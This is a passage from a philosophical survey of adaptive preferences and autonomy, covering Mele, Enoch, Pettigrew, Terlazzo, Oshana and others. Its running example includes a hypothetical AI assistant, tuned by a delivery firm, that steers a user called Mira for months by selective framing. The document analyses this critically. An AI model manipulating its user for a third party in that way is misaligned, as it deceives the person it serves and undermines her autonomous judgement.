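Mele discusses a similar problem about moral responsibility. Michael McKenna argues that the values young children start with are "just dumb luck", so how they acquired them does not matter when they first become slightly responsible for what they do. Mele asks us to imagine Mickey, a very nice little boy who is just reaching that stage. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already had a little control over the values the manipulators erased, because he had learned from the consequences of his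 behaviour and adjusted it.

This suggests a reply about autonomy. Parents cannot bypass a newborn's capacities for control, because it has none yet. As these capacities develop, the child begins to answer back, imitate some people and not others, and work out which rules make sense. Ordinary upbringing works increasingly through these capacities, while the brainwashers bypassed capacities that Beth already had. Children can also later shed most of what their parents teach them.

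The reply is weaker for an upbringing that aims to prevent questions. Some adults can't shed a fear of hell they acquired at four, and it is unclear whether anything bypassed their capacities or they had not yet developed them. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a sensible historical theory cannot require people to have created their own values. If people could act responsibly only from values they were already responsible for having, no child could ever start acting responsibly.

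### Whether a test of the present is enough

Sometimes a person's past matters only because of its effects on her now. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, recalls Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a vicious dictator, whose upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Wolf thinks this inability excuses him, however he came to have it, so he would have the same excuse if he had been born with it. Many real cases of oppression and abuse may be like this. If so, a theory that considers only people's present abilities could explain them just as well as one that also considers their history.

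Talbert denies that history has any direct bearing on blame. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. If she then hurts someone out of malice, Talbert thinks the victim may reasonably resent her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real. This is plausible, but it does not settle whether her preferences are her own. If she refused a treatment that would restore her old character, the manipulation would seem highly relevant to whether her family should respect that refusal.

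Pugh rejects historical conditions on autonomy itself. On his theory, a desire is autonomous if the person endorses it with rational preferences that fit the rest of her character. He imagines that subliminal advertising has made someone want to give to charity. She later learns this and objects to the method, but decides that giving to charity is good. It would be odd to insist that the desire can never be hers. Pugh accepts that his theory does not explain why a complete change of character like Beth's would undermine autonomy, and he denies that such changes in themselves threaten it.

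The charity case shows that a preference with a bad beginning can still become one's own. But the donor can assess her desire by values that the advertisement did not touch, while Beth has no such values left. Historical theorists can reasonably use this difference to explain why later reflection repairs some manipulated preferences and not others. It also suggests that the repair could come slowly. If Beth spends twenty years teaching, arguing and sometimes doubting, and could have given up philosophy during most of that time, it is hard to deny that the work is hers.

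I think the case of Ann and Beth gives some reason to believe that the past matters in itself, at least on the morning after. That reason is only as strong as the intuition behind it, which Frankfurt did not share, since he thought it didn't matter how people came to be wholehearted. The case supports a negative requirement much better than a positive one, and it gives little guidance about influences that leave most of a person's values in place.

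### The same preference from two conversations

In history F, Mira's assistant openly gave her accurate reasons for preferring deliveries, and she checked them. She attended to the process and did not resist it, so she meets Christman's 1991 conditions if she reasoned tolerably well and did not deceive herself. She already knows how her preference arose, so hearing about it would hardly alienate her from it. She formed the preference through her own judgement, which nothing bypassed.

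The theories disagree about History E, in which the assistant steered Mira for months by selective framing. Under the 1991 conditions, the verdict depends on what she would have done if she had noticed early on that the assistant kept mentioning wet bus stops and that a delivery firm had tuned it. Most people would have discounted its remarks or switched it off. Mira's preference is not autonomous if she would have done the same, but it is if she honestly would not have minded.

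The later test concerns Mira as she is today. If she learned about the firm, she might feel that her love of staying in was never really hers. Or she might resent the firm but still enjoy her quiet evenings, like the person who thinks her upbringing was too strict but is content with how she turned out. In that case the preference would be her own unless the firm's steering had distorted her reflection. The firm steered her by selective framing, which is much subtler than the drugs and intimidation on Christman's list.

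Mele's definition fits E badly. The brainwashers changed Beth while she slept, but Mira listened to the assistant and thought about what she heard. The assistant gave her a biased selection of facts, but it isn't clear that this bypassed her judgement. Even if it did, she could probably shed the preference, perhaps after one sunny afternoon in town with a friend, so she is not under compulsion in Mele's sense. That doesn't make her preference autonomous, because Mele allows that preferences can fail in other ways. But most people would say that something is wrong with E, and his theory does not identify what it is.

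An outsider would also struggle to tell E from F. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, argues that doctors cannot reliably trace where a patient's desire came from. They would have to establish when it formed and whether she was in control at the time, which could take psychological analysis, a detailed biography and interviews with people who were close to her then. They would also need her informed consent to investigate. Mira's council might have an advantage over the doctors if the firm kept records of her conversations. These could show what the assistant told her and what it left out, but not what she would have wanted if it had been fair.

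## The view that injustice in a preference's origins is what disqualifies it

Christman and Mele describe how a preference formed, but not whether anyone involved acted wrongly. Suppose a woman grew up in a village where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She may have learned this custom as other children learn table manners, without feeling any urge to resist it and without anyone tricking or hypnotising her. She now prefers to go hungry. Enoch argues that her preference is still not fully her own, because the society that formed it was treating her unjustly.

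### Why consent matters and why it is suspect

Enoch thinks everyone should accept that consent makes a huge difference to what other people may do, as when it turns what would have been a theft into a gift. He thinks everyone should also accept that people sometimes consent to their own oppression, and that their consent doesn't make it any less oppressive and may show how deep it goes.

Enoch criticises Mill for forgetting the second claim. Mill strongly condemned Mormon polygamy, but held that the state could not forcibly end it because the wives took part voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as decisive without asking how they came to give it, though he does not insist that the state should have intervened. He allows that Mill may have been making a better point, that custom taught women everywhere to think they had to marry, so the monogamous marriages of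 Mill's readers might not have been much more voluntary.

Enoch finds two values in autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word, and non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments. Non-alienation does more to explain the power of consent, because sovereignty is nearly the same thing as that power. A woman who agrees to become a man's third wife exercises her sovereignty regardless of what shaped her wish, and overruling her would violate it. It is less clear that she achieves non-alienation, because an unjust upbringing may have given her the commitments she is living by.

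### Settling for the best option on offer

Many people who seem to have adapted their preferences have only made the best of bad options. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent to compose great music, so she takes up philosophy. She still ranks the three careers in the same order, so her preferences have not adapted. They would adapt only if she came to rank philosophy above music, so that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

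Similarly, the Mormon woman may prefer being a third wife to being single in a community that stigmatises single women, and still prefer an equal marriage to either. If so, she has consented to one bad option over another, but not to having only bad options. Removing the option she chose would leave her worse off. Enoch thinks her choice may even have some of the value of autonomy, because choosing the least bad option is different from merely ending up with it.

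Enoch agrees that there is something irrational about the teenager's preference if her ranking really changes. She has learned nothing new about music or philosophy, and has only found it painful to want what she can't have. She is a little like someone who believes that the number of stars is even because a rich eccentric pays her to. But he denies that this makes her less autonomous. Someone who accepts her instruments is not stealing them if she gives them away because she now cares more about philosophy.

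### Enoch's criterion

The woman who goes hungry may endorse her preference at every level, so a test of endorsement would not identify what is wrong with it. Enoch thinks her endorsement makes her less autonomous, if anything. He also does not think the content of her preference is the problem. Another woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, and her choice could be her own. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the good one would still not be fully that person's own.

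Enoch thinks we have to describe a preference's history in moral terms, because he doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without them. Even a complete list of harmful influences would not explain what the items have in common. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped "in the appropriate way" by unjust conditions, meaning conditions that violate the holder's own rights or entitlements. This does not disqualify the preference of the fox in Aesop's fable, who stops wanting grapes he can't reach, because nobody wronged him by growing them too high. But suppose the fox was entitled to grapes within his reach, and Aesop took them away. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be fully his own.

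Several qualifications limit the criterion. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference. A person can also make the preference her own later, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its origins and still endorsing it, as long as the same injustice did not cause her endorsement. Injustice is also only one of the things that can reduce a preference's autonomy. If bad luck rather than injustice has taught a poor man to want very little, Enoch finds no fault with his autonomy unless there is some other defect, such as a desire that he himself rejects.

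The phrase "in the appropriate way" is the hardest part of the criterion to define. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and holds him for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He learns to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping caused this love, but it seems to be his own. Enoch suggests that, to be disqualified, a preference must be sensitive to the fact that the conditions were unjust, and admits that this leaves some things unclear.

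Taken literally, his suggestion would disqualify neither the robbed fox's preference nor the pianist's. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are gone, and would have done the same if a storm had taken them. Perhaps the injustice has to deprive a person of the very thing she stops wanting. The fox stopped wanting the grapes Aesop took, whereas the kidnapper's prisoner never stopped wanting to be free. Enoch does not put it this way, but it fits his examples, including the woman who no longer wants the food her society unfairly denies her.

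### What he thinks follows for interference

Enoch concludes that if injustice has shaped a choice in this way, the usual autonomy-based reason not to interfere with it weakens and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous, and supports it by comparing interference with help. We often have reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project, because this helps him write his own life story. We seem to have less reason if he wants to do it only because of injustices others have done to him.

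This comparison gives the conclusion some support, but not much. People often have no duty to help with a plan that they also have no right to stop. A surgeon, for instance, may not operate on a patient who refuses surgery, even if the refusal is confused.

Enoch himself also limits the conclusion. A weaker reason against interfering is not a reason in favour of it, and outsiders will often be unable to tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options. Interventions also tend to be costly and only partly successful. Most importantly, the woman's sovereignty is still at stake, and Enoch leaves the question of how much weight it has for later work. He also doesn't think that his view insults her, since the fault lies in her situation and she may be fully responsible for what she does.

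Suppose the teenager gave up on music because someone lied to her about her talent, and she then offers her instruments to a friend who doesn't know about the lie. Enoch thinks her consent may lack its full force, even though the friend did not deceive her. The friend's ignorance may still affect whether he acts as he should in accepting the instruments.

### Pettigrew's counterexamples

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees that a preference's history matters more than its content. He cites the Angel in the House, Virginia Woolf's portrait of a woman so unselfish that she took the leg of the chicken and sat in the draught. He suggests that we might find an equally selfless man strange but almost admirable if he had become that way after reflection, following a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society. But he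 doubts that a history of injustice always makes a preference less autonomous.

Pettigrew's first counterexample is a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes a source of meaning in his life, and he would now choose to fight alongside them even if he could win alone. Oppression caused this change by making his old approach useless, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the man's new preference is any less his own.

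In the second case, a society believes that men are naturally wise, so it never criticises or restrains boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but corrects them when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society is unjust to the women because it regards them as less capable of governing themselves, yet the women's values seem to be their own.

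Enoch could disagree about the second case, since he already holds that a good preference can lack autonomy if unjust means produced it, but he may not need to. If his criterion applies only when the injustice deprives people of what they stop wanting, it disqualifies neither the activist's preference nor the women's. Homophobia deprived the activist of safety, which he still wants. The girls lost only the freedom to be cruel without anyone objecting, and nobody is entitled to that. The criterion would still disqualify the preference in another of Pettigrew's examples, in which a lesbian in Britain in 2012 comes to prefer staying single because the law does not let her marry the woman she loves.

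Pettigrew also worries that the criterion is circular. He imagines a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward looking after themselves. Women become somewhat altruistic and men somewhat self-centred, neither to an unreasonable degree, and all are satisfied with the roles available. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences have adapted in a bad way. On Enoch's view, that depends in turn on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, not just that it would be hard to discover.

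The view is circular only if injustice depends on whether people get what they autonomously want. If the law bars women from all but the roles expected of them, one can call it unjust however content they are. But if anyone may take any role and people merely drift into the expected ones, it is hard to say what right anyone has violated, and Pettigrew's worry remains.

### Pettigrew's criterion

Pettigrew offers a different test in the Blog of the APA. He still supposes that the suspect preferences come from strong social pressure caused by injustice. But he thinks that whether such a preference can ground effective consent depends on exactly how it formed, and on how much room and how many resources that process left for the person's free agency.

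Fear of punishment leaves a person little freedom to think differently. The host with the ornament became truly generous because that was safer than pretending. A person who lacks information may be free to think differently but not have the resources to do so. Pettigrew describes a patient who agrees to an operation that may cure or kill him, because he has learned from films, school and his parents that only a productive life has value. Nothing stops him from thinking otherwise, but he has never come across another way of thinking.

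Attention is a better mechanism. Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one because society penalises childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Pretend play that once looked dull now looks like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a mother-in-law who thinks her son's wife unpolished but, after more careful thought, comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective.

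Holt's case is harder on Enoch's criterion. Society unjustly took away Holt's chance to live without children and without penalties, and Holt no longer wants that life, so the case looks like that of the robbed fox. Enoch could reply that the years spent with the child did much more to form the preference than the original pressure did, or that Holt has made the preference their own. But he suggests that making a preference one's own may require understanding what was wrong with its origins. If Holt never thought about the pressure, Holt might therefore still have an autonomy deficit on Enoch's view, though not on Pettigrew's. Pettigrew's verdict seems better, since a parent can love a child knowingly without having a theory of social injustice.

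His own test requires us to tell attention from consolation. Holt cannot easily stop being a parent, so Holt has a strong motive to find the pretend play meaningful. Someone in a forced marriage might likewise pay her husband close attention and come to admire him, partly because she can't leave. An observer, and perhaps Holt too, might struggle to tell seeing more clearly from believing a comforting story.

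Pettigrew also leaves open why this test requires the pressure to be unjust. If fear leaves little room for agency, it would seem to do so even when the threat behind it is fair. The mechanism could then explain the defect without any appeal to injustice, and his account would be closer to Mele's than to Enoch's.

### The options a person had

Terlazzo argues in *Adaptive preferences and children's options* that a preference is autonomous only if the person who developed it had encountered live and valuable alternatives. An option is presumably live if the person could seriously consider taking it up. The account is "indirectly" substantive because it requires the alternatives to be valuable, but not what the person ends up wanting. A woman who wants her husband to make all the family's decisions can therefore be autonomous if she formed this preference when worthwhile alternatives were open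 to her.

Terlazzo wants to answer critics who say that talk of adaptive preferences treats adults like children who don't know what is good for them. A preference does not fail her test merely because outsiders find it degrading. She thinks we owe adults respect for the adaptive preferences they already have, whereas children can still encounter better options before their preferences form.

Terlazzo's test and Enoch's give different results when nobody is to blame. If a drought leaves a village with no worthwhile way of life except herding goats, a boy who grows up wanting to herd goats fails Terlazzo's test but not Enoch's. Conversely, the teenager who hears a lie about her musical talent may still have several good careers to choose from, so she might pass Terlazzo's test while failing Enoch's. Terlazzo's result seems too harsh if the boy knows about other lives but cannot reach them.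 But her account explains why a narrow upbringing is a problem even when it wrongs no one.

### Severe constraint as a loss of autonomy

The philosopher Marina Oshana argues that autonomy takes more than control over one's motives and the freedom to act on one's will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she requires that a person actually have power and authority over the choices that shape her life. Her best-known example is a woman under the Taliban who cannot support herself, travel alone or keep legal custody of her children. Oshana holds that even if the woman approves of all this, she is not autonomous, because other people control her life. Similarly, on Oshana's view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be.

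Oshana's claim is about whole lives, not single preferences. Herr explains in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* that Oshana can grant that the woman's original decision to accept subservience was autonomous in itself. Conversely, a prisoner who has just left jail may be autonomous even if he would rather go back. Oshana therefore gives a reason to doubt that authentic preferences are enough for a self-governing life, but she does not offer a test for disqualifying a preference.

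Critics object that it is disrespectful to contradict a competent woman about what matters in her own life, and Diana Meyers points out that some people flourish by resisting harsh regimes. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Oshana's theory is about the opportunities people need to make and carry out important decisions, while procedural theories are about the skills they need. This seems right, so one can accept what Oshana says about the Taliban woman's life without deciding whether the woman's religious commitments are her own.

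### Whether people who disagree about justice could use these tests

Applying Enoch's criterion requires knowing what people are entitled to. He replies that we rarely need a complete theory of justice for this, since it is often enough to identify clear injustices. That is true of slavery, or of a law that forbids some people to marry. But on a very demanding theory, injustice has shaped nearly everyone's preferences, and few of those preferences are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this as a sad fact about politics, but it would make his criterion much less useful for picking out particular preferences.

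Pettigrew also has to identify unjust pressure, although people who disagree about justice might still agree that a particular family ruled through fear or that a particular school taught only one view. Terlazzo needs a view about which options are valuable, and Oshana needs one about which parts of life people should control. Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning that it takes a stand on what is a good way to live.

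Herr describes women for whom these assumptions are in dispute. Members of the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt, whom the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied, teach one another how to live piously. They are the first women in Egypt's history to hold public meetings in mosques, but they leave sermons and the leading of prayers to men. They cultivate modesty, fear of God, and the ability to bear hardship without complaint. A liberal critic and a member of the movement could agree on every fact about how she acquired these virtues and still disagree about whether her upbringing had wronged her. They would then also disagree about whether her preferences were autonomous by Enoch's standard, so they could not use it to settle their dispute.

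Enoch expects such disagreement. He rejects the idea that politics must be neutral about justice, but accepts that people sometimes have to set questions of justice aside to live together. His criterion may be true even if opponents cannot agree on how to apply it, but they could not then use it as a neutral rule for deciding whose preferences to discount.

Herr also warns against relying on invented examples. Most Afghan women seem to have resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or subtly, and the few who sincerely agreed with them often gained status by enforcing them on others. Someone who began with Oshana's example might badly misjudge how many women in such conditions have adapted.

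### If the council closed the line unfairly

In history B, Mira came to think the town not worth visiting after her bus line closed, without noticing the change. Suppose the council had run out of money and cut services evenly. By Enoch's criterion, her case is then like the ordinary fox's, and no injustice makes her preference less her own. Suppose instead that the council closed the line because a leading councillor owned the delivery firm. If this violated Mira's rights, her case is like that of the fox whose grapes Aesop stole, and her preference has an autonomy deficit, though probably a small one.

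Mira's mind could be the same in both versions, and she might have to read the council's minutes to find out which one she was in. Enoch can accept this, because he denies that autonomy depends only on a person's psychology. But the difference between the versions seems to have more to do with what the council owes Mira than with how far the preference is hers. One could say that the council wronged her, and must not use her answer as an excuse, without saying that her preference is any less her own.

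In history D, Mira's family raised her never to expect to travel. If the line closed only last year, the reason for closing it cannot have shaped her upbringing, so it does not affect Enoch's verdict on her preference. The council's conduct could matter if it had unfairly neglected her district for decades and her parents had lowered their hopes as a result. And if her parents let their sons travel but kept their daughters at home, they may have wronged her themselves, however good the council's reasons were.

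Terlazzo's test gives the same answer whether or not the closure was fair. The answer depends in B on whether Mira had any other practical way to reach the town while her view of it was changing, and in D on whether she ever came across a life that included travel. The reason for the closure makes no difference to Oshana either, since an honest budget cut can take away as much control over one's life as a corrupt one. Pettigrew would ask how Mira's view changed. If her parents punished her for asking about the town, she resembles the host with the ornament. In B nobody threatened her or kept information from her, but she didn't pay the town close attention either, so his examples do not settle her case.

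The council would have trouble applying Enoch's or Pettigrew's test fairly, because it would have to judge whether it had treated Mira unjustly before deciding how much weight to give her answer. If it found that it had not, it could keep citing her preference for deliveries in its own defence.

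## The view that adaptive preferences are not a special class

Enoch thinks the ordinary fox's preference is no less autonomous for having adapted, and Nussbaum thinks many people are better off when they stop wanting what they cannot have. Some philosophers go further. Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation never makes a preference defective. Donald Bruckner argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and H. E. Baber argues that most people in the standard examples have not adapted their preferences.

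### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dorsey takes no position in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* on whether the standard examples are defective. He argues only that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. One way to spell out the argument is this:

1. If adaptation by itself made preferences defective, every adaptive preference would be at least slightly defective.
2. Some adaptive preferences are not defective at all. Someone who gets over a lover who has left her, for example, is usually none the worse for it.
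3. When an adaptive preference does seem defective, it has some other fault, such as resting on a false belief or harming its holder. A preference with the same fault would be just as defective if it had formed in another way.
4. The other fault therefore explains the defect, and adaptation adds nothing.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. We can test it by comparing Mira in history B, who came to think the town not worth visiting after her bus line closed, with her neighbour Olga, who thought the same when the bus still ran every half hour. Only Mira's preference has adapted, but both women tell the council that they prefer deliveries, say the market is shabby, enjoy staying in, and would stand by their answer on reflection.

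If the market is lively, both women are wrong about it and are missing something. If neither can reach a clinic without the bus, they are in equal danger. So far, adaptation makes no difference to how well their answers indicate what is good for them.

One might reply that Mira's opinion is worse evidence than Olga's, because Mira would have stopped liking the market whatever it was like, whereas Olga went there and judged it. But then the women differ in more than adaptation. If Olga had instead taken her opinion from a grandmother who hated crowds, and would have kept it however good the market was, it would deserve no more trust than Mira's. Dorsey can accept that adaptation is a useful warning sign, since it often makes people's opinions insensitive to the facts in this way.

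*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies a real mistake in some of these preferences, that of letting an option's unavailability change one's view of its qualities. But Olga makes a similar mistake if she lets her grandmother's dislike of crowds settle whether the vegetables are fresh. Mira and Olga have both let something irrelevant affect their judgement, and it is unclear why Mira's mistake needs its own theory.

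The argument is weaker against people who think adaptation matters only in combination with something else. Two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together, so a single pair of cases cannot show that adaptation never matters. Still, anyone who thinks adaptation matters should be able to describe two cases that differ only in adaptation, where the adapted preference is worse. The most promising difference between Mira and Olga is that the council took away something Mira used to enjoy. This affects what the council owes her, but it does not obviously make her preference defective.

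### Endorsing a preference after the fact

Bruckner assumes that ordinary preferences give people reasons to act, although other considerations can defeat those reasons. He also points out that people's past choices generally influence their preferences. A person who has played the cello for ten years may prefer it to the violin largely because of that experience, and hardly anyone thinks she should ignore the preference. Bruckner thinks that preferences that have adjusted to the available options likewise give people reasons to act, unless other considerations defeat them.

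The presumption can fail, and for Bruckner, whether it does depends on the person's own appraisal. As Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person who holds it would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. A preference that passes this test gives her a genuine reason for action, just as her other preferences do.

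Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Forbidding her to play would do her real harm, despite what her parents did. The example supports Bruckner's claim that a preference can still matter even if it has a bad origin. It is less helpful for judging a preference the morning after it was changed overnight, since Amy has had years to find out what she likes about tennis.

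Breakey argues that people can endorse preferences caused by scarcity because most people want to be happy and hopeless desires make them unhappy. Such desires bring disappointment, anxiety about things outside one's control and the discomfort of craving, and they compete with achievable aims. The Stoics and Epicureans built their ethics on this insight. A person who drops a hopeless desire for the sake of her happiness can therefore approve of the change later, even if it was largely unconscious.

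A resigned person, by contrast, still wants the thing but has come to believe that nothing she does will help or that her wants do not matter. Breakey thinks many of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are cases of resignation. A utilitarian can then accept what a woman wants and reject her belief that her wants do not matter.

Critics may object that a very talented person who lowers her ambitions to avoid frustration wastes her life, however sincerely she approves of it. Bruckner resists this objection, but he admits that his test needs more work, because people can endorse plainly irrational preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and requiring them to reflect with full information would demand too much.

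### People who would still take the better option

Baber's case for scepticism in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) starts by distinguishing preferences from felt cravings. On this account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. People can therefore prefer something they don't crave or have never thought of. For example, a student who picks Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer Sanskrit.

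On this account the fox never stopped preferring the grapes, because he was always disposed to jump for them if they came within reach. He only stopped yearning for them, which was sensible because yearning would not have brought them closer. Baber ranks the outcomes for the fox and for two of the women Nussbaum interviewed as follows.

| | Best | Settles for | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | Grapes, no frustration | No grapes, no frustration | No grapes, frustration |
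| Jayamma | Better job, no frustration | Present job, no frustration | Present job, frustration |
| Vasanti | Home, no beatings | Home, occasional beatings | No home, no beatings |

Vasanti was choosing between bundles of good and bad things, as everyone does. Baber turns down summer teaching and the money that comes with it, but does not prefer having less money. Similarly, Vasanti did not prefer being beaten, but she had good reason to expect to be homeless if she left. When her family took her back, contrary to custom, she chose a home without beatings. Narayan's women who veil to keep their income from the shrine are making a similar trade-off. The mother in *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* also makes one when she lets her ten-year-old daughter marry because she cannot feed her. She knows child marriage is harmful and does not think it good that the girl is marrying.

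If this is right, attempts to repair these women's preferences are misdirected. Baber finds the diagnosis insulting and argues that poor women mainly need money and decent public services such as roads, electricity and policing.

The explanation is convincing for Vasanti and the mother, who plainly disliked what they accepted. It is less convincing for the women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water after a government programme. Baber holds that they had preferred clean water all along and only learned that they could get it. But if a preference is whatever a person would choose once informed, almost any choice that follows new information will reveal an old preference. The same difficulty arises with the fox, who jumps when the grapes come within reach. He would do so whether he had wanted them all along or had stopped wanting them and then started again, as Elster expected in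 cases of sour grapes.

Baber also discusses surveys in which many women, including 96% in Rwanda, said that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. Some may have been reporting the local rules, since people who have never encountered another moral code have little reason to distinguish what is permitted from what is right. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria, and over a similar period from 39% to 10% in Benin. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. Baber infers that better information changed the answers. It may have, but the local rules could also have changed, and schools teach values as well as facts. Because such answers can shift within a decade, they are a poor basis for claims about what women deeply want.

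### Leaving people's attitudes as they are

Baber corrects preferences for missing information, but many subjectivists about well-being make larger corrections. They hold that things are good for a person because of her favourable attitudes towards them, but they count only the attitudes she would have in ideal conditions, for example if she were fully autonomous. They do this partly because an oppressed woman who has learned to want very little would otherwise seem to be doing well once she got it.

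*Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (Lemaire 2021) argues that subjectivists should not use ideal conditions to erase or replace adaptive attitudes, and that a simpler subjectivism can still explain why the woman's well-being should not be limited to getting what she has adapted to.

Subjectivism can allow that a person could have attitudes other than her present ones. Suppose a woman has come to like a life of housework but would love teaching if she tried it. She benefits from the quiet evenings she likes now, but she might benefit more from a life in which she loved teaching and could do it. A subjectivist can say this without claiming that her present tastes are false or that an idealised version of her knows better.

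This avoids an awkward implication of idealised theories, that a woman's good may depend on the wishes of someone she will never become. But if a person's life can go better because she comes to love what she gets, others could apparently improve it by making her love whatever is cheapest to supply. A subjectivist needs some way to block this conclusion, and information alone may not be enough. Fumagalli, in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, defends the rival approach of tying welfare to informed preferences. The sceptics about adaptation therefore do not share one theory of well-being. Baber needs a correction for information to explain the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, while Lemaire wants to leave adaptive attitudes in place.

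### One preference at two times of life

Terlazzo replies that an adaptive preference can be good for a person from her current perspective even if acquiring it was bad for her. Her argument concerns transformative experiences, which change a person's values so much that she judges her life by new standards afterwards.

Suppose a woman hoped at eighteen to study medicine, but her country's medical schools admitted only men. She married a farmer instead. At fifty she loves the farm, her friends live nearby, and going to medical school would mean leaving nearly everything she values. The farm is now better for her than medicine would be. But at eighteen she may have had more to gain from becoming a doctor, and she would have loved that work.

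Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be true on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. If so, Bruckner can be right that the woman of fifty has good reason to stay on her farm, and reformers can still be right to open the medical schools to her granddaughter. It would be a mistake to cite the grandmother's contentment as an argument against the reform, or the reform as a reason to move her.

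Dorsey could accept all this and say that the path to the farm was worse for the girl because it led to a less good life, and that it would have been equally bad for her if she had drifted into farming when every medical school was open to her. Terlazzo's argument explains why the worry about adaptive preferences is often about the future, but it does not show that adaptation itself is the defect.

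### Implanted preferences

Beth is a harder case for the sceptics. Brainwashers gave her a passion for philosophy overnight. She would endorse it on reflection, so by Bruckner's test it gives her as good a reason as any other preference. Perhaps it does, since she has to live by some values today and these are the only ones she has. But if Beth's preference is less her own than Ann's, the test cannot explain why.

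Baber faces a similar problem with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, whom she treats as people whose preferences really changed. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged to leave the bank with the robbers. She may simply have thought this safer than waiting for the police to storm the vault, which would make her another person choosing the least bad option. But she later said that one's values change in such a situation, and she stayed friends with one of the robbers. Baber holds that autonomy is valuable only as a means to satisfying preferences. It seems to follow that if Ehnmark's preference was informed, going with the robbers was better for her, regardless of what they did to her values.

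Dorsey is in a stronger position because his claim is narrower. He can say that Beth's preference is defective because someone manipulated her, and that this has nothing to do with adaptation. Brainwashing need not make a person's wants fit her options, and could just as easily leave Beth longing for a job she has no chance of getting. But this reply requires an account of manipulation, which the argument about adaptation does not provide.

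### Why the complaint survives

In *Sour grapes*, Elster asked how anyone could defend the fox's exclusion from the grapes by citing a preference that the exclusion had caused. If adapted preferences are as good as any others, it might seem that someone who takes a thing away can dispose of the owner's complaint by waiting until the owner stops missing it.

Baber argues that people whose adapted preferences persist can still be worse off for lacking what they no longer want. As a dieter, she has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter without craving any. This helps her cope, but she would still be better off if someone invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton. Similarly, if Mira would take the bus again once it ran, the closure still leaves her worse off even though she has stopped minding.

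But suppose the council reopens the line, Mira makes several trips, and she still prefers her kitchen. She has now lost the preference as well as the craving, so on Baber's view she no longer loses anything by the closure. She may still have a complaint, just as a man is entitled to get his stolen bicycle back even if he has since lost interest in cycling. Sceptics can appeal to such entitlements, unless they are utilitarians who recognise only claims based on satisfying preferences. Elster's question is still a problem for those utilitarians, though perhaps in fewer cases than he thought.

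Breakey also limits the problem by distinguishing two uses of an adapted preference. Because the preference made sense in its holder's circumstances, it gives her good reason to grant or withhold consent about her own life, but it gives little guidance on how to distribute opportunities to people in other circumstances. Mira's answer, for example, is a reason to bring her groceries but a weak reason to leave the town's teenagers without a bus.

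Options can also matter to people who do not take them. Some theorists measure a person's freedom partly by how she ranks her options, which seems to imply that adapting to a narrow life makes her freer. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings*, argues that we can avoid this implication without filtering out adapted preferences, because a person's overall preferences still contain information about whether having an option helps her express who she is. Mira, for instance, might like staying in but also want it to be her choice. If there is no bus, staying in is less of a choice and so expresses less about who she is.

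### If adaptation is harmless and manipulation is not

Suppose the sceptics are right that adaptation is never the defect, but that manipulation does reduce a preference's authority. Elster's theory then needs the most revision, since he defined the suspect class by adaptation. Colburn's revision still holds, because his test for covert influence applies whether or not an influence makes people want what they can get. Sen and Nussbaum can still treat contentment as weak evidence of well-being, and need only admit that a contented person who was never deprived can be as wrong about her health as one who was. Khader's definition would have to rely almost entirely on a preference's conflict with basic flourishing.

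Bruckner's test is close to that of endorsement accounts and so lends them support, but they share his difficulty with the case of Beth. If adaptive preferences are not a special class, Christman's and Mele's accounts are unaffected, since neither objects to adaptation as such and both try to explain what is wrong with brainwashing. Enoch's account is little affected, because on his view manipulation would count as one more way of wronging someone.

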